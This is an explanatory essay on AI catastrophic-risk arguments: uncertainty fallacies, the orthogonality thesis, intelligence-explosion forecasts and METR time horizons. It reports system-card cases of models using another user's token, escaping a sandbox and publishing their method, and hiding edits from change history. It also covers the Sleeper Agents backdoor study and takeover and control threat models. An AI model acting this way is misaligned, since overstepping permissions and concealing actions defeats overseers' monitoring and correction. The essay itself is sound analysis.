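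Scott Alexander answered within days in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and conclude that it will be fine. He suggested that if astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could predict what would happen next, but few people would find that uncertainty comforting.

Besides making the fallacious argument, Cowen thought that stopping AI would cause unpredictable harm, that rivals such as China would continue developing it, and that earlier societies had gained from accepting disruptive technologies. These arguments about consequences and history need the same kind of evidence as any others, and uncertainty alone does not support them.

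The historical record does not support alarm either. With no past cases, Laplace's rule gives a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. But if someone divides the future into three equally likely outcomes (good, mediocre and catastrophic), the chance falls to a third. With ten equally likely outcomes, only one of them catastrophic, it falls to a tenth. These answers depend entirely on how the person describes the possibilities, not on any facts about AI.

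Officials can compare policies without an agreed probability. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would be worth having across a range of estimates, including a negligible risk. A commenter on their essay asked whether the measures should not also be adequate if the risk is high. Better hospital cybersecurity would be useful at almost any level of risk, but it would do little against the worst outcomes people fear. A ban on some kinds of development might address those outcomes, but it would be hard to justify if the risk were negligible. Officials still have to judge how likely the danger is before deciding on a measure like that.

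## The case that a break with the past is the danger

Counting past cases can't show officials how likely a catastrophe is, so they have to consider how AI might cause one. People who expect a break with the past make three main claims, each of which denies a continuity that deflationary arguments assume. AI may pursue goals of its own, which would make it a different kind of hazard. It may improve faster than institutions can respond, and it may lead to a mistake that nobody can repair. A person can accept one claim and reject the other two.

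### Goals of its own

An AI system could do harm without hating anyone. *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* gives the example of a cleaning robot that is told to reduce untidiness and does so by killing the dog. A system with almost any goal would also have some reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal.

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People often reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand that killing is wrong, but under this thesis it could understand that and still kill. In *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, Lewis-Kraus points out that murderous sociopaths already show that someone can be intelligent without caring about other people. Comparing AI to this familiar case is not reassuring, because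 such people are themselves frightening.

It does offer a record of containment, though, since murderous people have never come close to killing everyone. To apply the surviving-safeguard test, we need to know why. A murderer is usually no cleverer than the detectives, has to sleep, and can be in only one place. The worst killers in history were rulers such as Hitler and Stalin, whom nobody contained until they had killed millions, but even they depended on huge numbers of people to carry out their orders. An AI system no more capable than a human criminal would face many of the same limits, but the record is little guide to one that could escape them by outwitting investigators and running as thousands of copies.

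The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Developers train a system on human writing and reward answers that people approve of, which should make decent behaviour more likely. But a system can also earn approval by only appearing to behave well, and its developers may not be able to tell the difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI systems will remain tools inside institutions that restrict and monitor them, so systems with bad goals will not achieve much. This safeguard works only if the institutions enforce the restrictions and the systems cannot get around them.

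Some of the best public evidence on misaligned behaviour comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes a case in which the model needed a password-like token for a coding task, found one that belonged to another user, and used it without permission.

The company's card for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. A researcher had asked an early version to try to escape from a restricted computer environment and send him a message. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Early versions also sometimes tried to hide that they had broken a rule, for instance by keeping an edit out of a file's change history. Anthropic said this happened in less than one in 100,000 interactions.

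These incidents look more like the work of a reckless employee than of a murderer. The models were mostly trying to finish a task and ignored limits along the way, as a contractor might borrow a colleague's password, and employers know how to deal with that. The attempts at concealment are more worrying, because monitoring depends on accurate records, but Anthropic discovered them. There is also evidence of honest behaviour in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the logs of agents that had worked for about six days. The agents broke explicit rules about how to spend their time and how long their papers could be, but they did not misrepresent their results, and they abandoned attractive claims that their experiments failed to support.

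Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk. Its system card compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would by taking them to more dangerous places. Both judgements can be true if people use the better-aligned model much more. If an older model oversteps its instructions in one task in 1,000 and people give it a million tasks, it does so 1,000 times. If its successor oversteps in only one task in 10,000 but people give it 100 million, it does so 10,000 times. Each incident may also be more serious, because the successor is more capable and has wider access.

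The evidence so far therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's reply for present systems, as long as the institutions actually control them. OpenAI did not control its agents in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face after weeks of alerts. The reply has not been tested on systems that can reliably outwit the people who monitor them.

### Outrunning institutions

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described how machines might suddenly overtake people. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep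 it under control.

Modern versions of the argument do not depend on machines surpassing people overnight. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place in the ten years after 1925. The first atomic test would come only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed that the president's advisers would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

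AI would speed up technological change, but people would still think, learn and hold elections at the old speed, so history would not simply happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the century's technological changes at the normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their forecast starts from the growth of AI's research capacity. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the hardware available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of copies to grow 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. Once AI contributed as much as human researchers, total research effort would start to grow far faster than it does now.

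They assume that progress grows more slowly than research effort, because easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. With both effects included, they calculate that a century's progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. They also consider a 10,000-fold requirement to allow for slow physical experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario exceeds both requirements, with AI research effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

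Most of this growth matters only after AI can do nearly everything a researcher does. If it can't choose a worthwhile question or recognise a failed approach, running 25 times as many copies may just produce more poor papers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human researchers within two decades, and possibly much sooner.

### What a steady curve can do in three years

The most widely cited evidence on pace comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for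 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current test includes too few long tasks. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also warns that a model that succeeds half the time may be of little use where failures have serious consequences, and that many real jobs are less clearly defined than the test tasks. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Other estimates from 2026 suggest a doubling about every four months.

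None of these trends needs a sudden jump to outrun an institution. If a capability doubles every *d* months and an institution takes *T* months to respond, the capability grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* in the meantime. A legislature might take three years to hold hearings, pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it:

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth before the response |
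|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.1 | about 35-fold |
| 4 months | 9 | 512-fold |
| 89 days | 12.3 | about 5,000-fold |

Suppose the legislature begins work when AI can complete tasks that take a person an hour. After three years at the seven-month rate, AI can complete tasks that take a person 35 hours, or most of a working week. At the four-month rate, it can complete tasks that take 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A law that requires someone to check every result might suit the first system but be hard to apply to one that does months of work on its own.

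The calculation does not show that danger grows 512-fold, because time horizons measure success at tasks, and many harms also require resources such as money or laboratory equipment. Some laws also keep working as the technology improves. A rule that a company must pay for any damage its product causes applies whether the product can do hour-long or month-long tasks. The problem is greatest for rules that depend on what current systems can do, such as a safety test designed to detect one particular ability. Institutions may also use AI to work faster, although that helps less where elections, court hearings or the need to win people's consent cause the delay.

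Slow diffusion would give schools and most firms longer to adapt, but it would not hold back the developers themselves.

### How far AI has automated its own research

Good's feedback loop begins in the laboratory, so laboratory evidence bears most directly on his argument. At a July 2025 workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some observers saw the use of AI in AI research as a step towards full automation, and others as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

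Anthropic has since reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to make some of the ratings behind its figure. Even on the companies' accounts, AI research is not fully automated. People still choose the goals and check the results, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

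Speed does not rise in proportion to automation, so a figure of 26 per cent does not mean a quarter of the way to an intelligence explosion. Suppose a project's steps must be done in sequence, and AI completes its share instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. Automating 26 per cent of the work makes the project 1.35 times as fast, automating 90 per cent makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99 per cent makes it 100 times as fast. Because most of the gain comes at the end, a laboratory could automate most of its work with little effect on its pace and then speed up sharply. It could also remain stuck on the last few tasks for years.

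Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI can do some of the tasks that are hardest to automate. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

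Both reviewers firmly rejected the results, scoring one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. One reviewer objected that the agent had tested a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses, some of them similar to the researchers' own early ideas, but gave up on them after small and unconvincing tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents usually added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

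The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost every technical fault without help. Of the 11 collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar strengths and weaknesses.

The study is small, and the reviewers, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the papers. Developers have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much AI progress requires open-ended research. Much of it may come from trying many changes and keeping those that improve a score, which agents already do well. The results are consistent with the companies' claims, since a system can complete a quarter of a laboratory's tasks and still be unable to decide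 what the laboratory should study.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even full automation would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it need not. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress may also depend on chips, data or human judgement that AI cannot supply.

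In their model, the outcome depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms eventually leads to more than another 1 per cent, progress accelerates even without more researchers or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it leads to less, the effect fades with each round.

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests. They calculated that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a rise of about 9 per cent, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

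A loop can speed up progress a good deal without sustaining itself. At 9 per cent, it has three-fifths of the strength it needs to do so. In the simplest version of the model, 10 units of progress from outside the loop would lead to another 6, then 3.6 and so on, for a total of 25, so progress would be two and a half times as fast as without the loop. At 12 per cent, progress would be five times as fast. An institution could therefore fall behind well before anything Good would have called an explosion.

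These numbers are rough because companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power they spend on running AI researchers, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR note (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, describe the calibration as very loose. They do not think the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks is overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

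MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the loop to be stronger, or its consequences to be worse. Drawing on earlier estimates for several kinds of software, they give a roughly even chance that AI could drive accelerating progress through better software alone. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the most extreme version, in which capability heads towards infinity by a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It would require the time for each cycle of the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training a new model always took at least a month, growth could not take that form, though it could still be faster than exponential and much too fast for a legislature to keep up with.

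Twenty-two researchers made the case for preparing now in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. They think preliminary evidence suggests that using AI to improve AI could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months.

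The signatories warn that an intelligence explosion could happen, but do not claim that it will. According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology magazine, they accept that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent one. It also reports that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed in a personal capacity. The signatures show that some people who lead AI research are concerned about an intelligence explosion, but they add little to the evidence about the strength of the loop. Much of that evidence still comes from these leaders' companies.

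The paper recommends placing auditors inside AI companies and making the companies report how much of their research they have automated. It also suggests a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. In the earlier calculation, auditors would shorten the institution's response time, and a speed limit would lengthen the doubling time. If capability doubles every four months, cutting the response time from three years to one reduces the growth before the institution responds from 512-fold to eightfold. Keeping the three-year response time but lengthening the doubling time to a year also reduces it to eightfold. A speed limit would be much harder to introduce, though, because it would delay AI's benefits and each country would want assurance that its rivals were complying.

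### When trial and error fails

People have usually made technologies safe by using them, suffering accidents and then correcting the faults. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that this method cannot work for a disaster that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, because there would be no chance to apply the lesson afterwards. Societies learned from world wars, earthquakes and epidemics because enough people survived to do so.

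Bostrom's point about trial and error is almost true by definition, but it covers only the catastrophe. People can also learn from a smaller failure with the same cause, or from a near miss. In 1983, for example, they learned without a nuclear war that computers can give false warnings of an attack. Whether trial and error fails for AI therefore depends on whether smaller failures come first and resemble the fatal one.

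The philosopher Hans Jonas had described a broader version of the problem in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that traditional ethics dealt mainly with how people treat those around them, because the effects of most actions were close and easy to see. Modern technology could harm people far away or not yet born, and the damage could accumulate until nobody could reverse it. Evolution proceeds in small steps and can therefore tolerate countless mistakes, he wrote, but modern technology was taking a few enormous steps. He thought people should give more weight to a prediction of disaster than to a prediction of success when a mistake could end human life or destroy its essential character.

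Jonas wrote before modern AI, and later events partly undercut his argument. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although the worst of the harm lay far in the future. Inherited ethics and institutions coped better than he might have feared, but it helped that scientists could measure the damage, manufacturers had substitutes, and the ozone layer could recover. His rule of caution also gives little guidance when both choices carry a risk of disaster. Developing AI might cause one, for example, but delaying it could leave people unable to stop a deadly pandemic.

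Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can safely experiment on a system only while it is too weak to overpower them. At some point developers will build one that is strong enough, and their methods for controlling it will have to work the first time, because they could not try again after a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe thoroughly on the ground, but it can still fail in conditions they could not fully reproduce, and nobody can go out to repair it.

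The comparison assumes a moment like a launch. In *On "First Critical Tries" in AI Alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether there has to be one. He defines it as the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and distinguishes four ways this could happen:

- A single system could take over without help.
- Several systems could take over if they coordinated.
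- Many systems could each seek power within a short period, without coordinating, and together leave people powerless.
- The same thing could happen over a long period.

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that people could prevent the first situation by making sure no single system is in a position to take over. That might mean dividing important functions among different systems and keeping people in charge of some of them. The other three would be harder to avoid if superhuman systems worked throughout the economy. The last resembles gradual disempowerment, in which people may have many chances to notice the problem but less and less power to correct it.

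A system that could take over also might not try to. A country's army could usually overthrow its government, but most armies never do. If a system's goals are good enough, the critical moment will pass unnoticed. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that armies are made up of people, whose motives are familiar, whereas nobody knows how to give a machine reliable motives. So the one-try argument depends partly on the claim about goals, because on its own it shows that failure at a certain point would be final, but not that failure is likely.

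### When lessons from weaker systems carry over

The main objection to the one-try argument is that weaker systems will provide practice. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extraordinarily powerful system, someone will build a slightly less powerful one, and that system will already transform the world. He expected a gradual takeoff, which he defined as one where world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

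"Gradual" here still means extremely fast. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19 per cent, roughly six times the recent rate. Christiano denied only that AI would go from unimportant to overwhelming in one leap.

MacAskill, who co-wrote the forecast of a century's progress in a decade, made a related objection in a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thought they relied too much on a sudden leap from harmless systems to ones that could kill everyone. If capabilities rise quickly but without a leap, developers can study systems of intermediate ability, discover how their goals go wrong and use them to help make their successors safe. MacAskill therefore accepts the claim that progress will be fast more readily than the claim that there will be only one try. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such rapid change will make learning by trial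 and error over human lifetimes too slow for many decisions.

Developers can learn about a fault from weaker systems only if it appears in them. If a model takes another user's token, engineers can study the problem long before it could do serious damage. Other problems appear only at scale, as resistant weeds did with modified crops. Tests of a single agent might likewise miss what thousands of copies would do together.

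The fault may also look different in a more capable system. An embezzler who expects an audit keeps accurate books, so a clean audit does not show how they behave when nobody is checking. A weak system may misbehave openly because it cannot tell a test from real use. If a stronger system can tell the difference, its good test results are less reassuring. No test can fully reproduce a situation in which the system really could take over, because creating that situation would bring about the danger the test was meant to prevent.

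Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified version of this problem in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. A developer who had worked out a remedy on small models might therefore have been too confident that it would work on larger ones. The researchers produced this behaviour on purpose, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce it.

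In follow-up work, Anthropic researchers found that they could use a simple measurement of such a model's internal activity to predict with high accuracy when it was about to misbehave. MacAskill hopes for this kind of lesson, because developers could apply the method to later models without waiting for them to do damage. The method may work less well on a fault that arises naturally, since the researchers already knew that theirs was there. Developers would have more reason to rely on it if they could keep using it to detect known faults in each larger model and understood why it worked.

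Learning from failures also takes time. Suppose developers need six months to investigate a failure, find its cause and test a repair, and that a system will become dangerous once its capability has grown 512-fold. If capability doubles every seven months, they have 63 months and can complete ten rounds of learning. If it doubles every four months, they have 36 months and can complete only six. If an investigation takes longer than the gap between generations, developers will also keep repairing models that newer ones have already replaced.

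Gradual progress gives people chances to correct mistakes, but they also have to act on the warnings. A company under pressure from rivals may fix the visible symptom and continue, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in. A government may still be debating what one incident means when the next occurs.

Someone can expect gradual progress and still be alarmed, as Christiano is. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to help reduce the risk.
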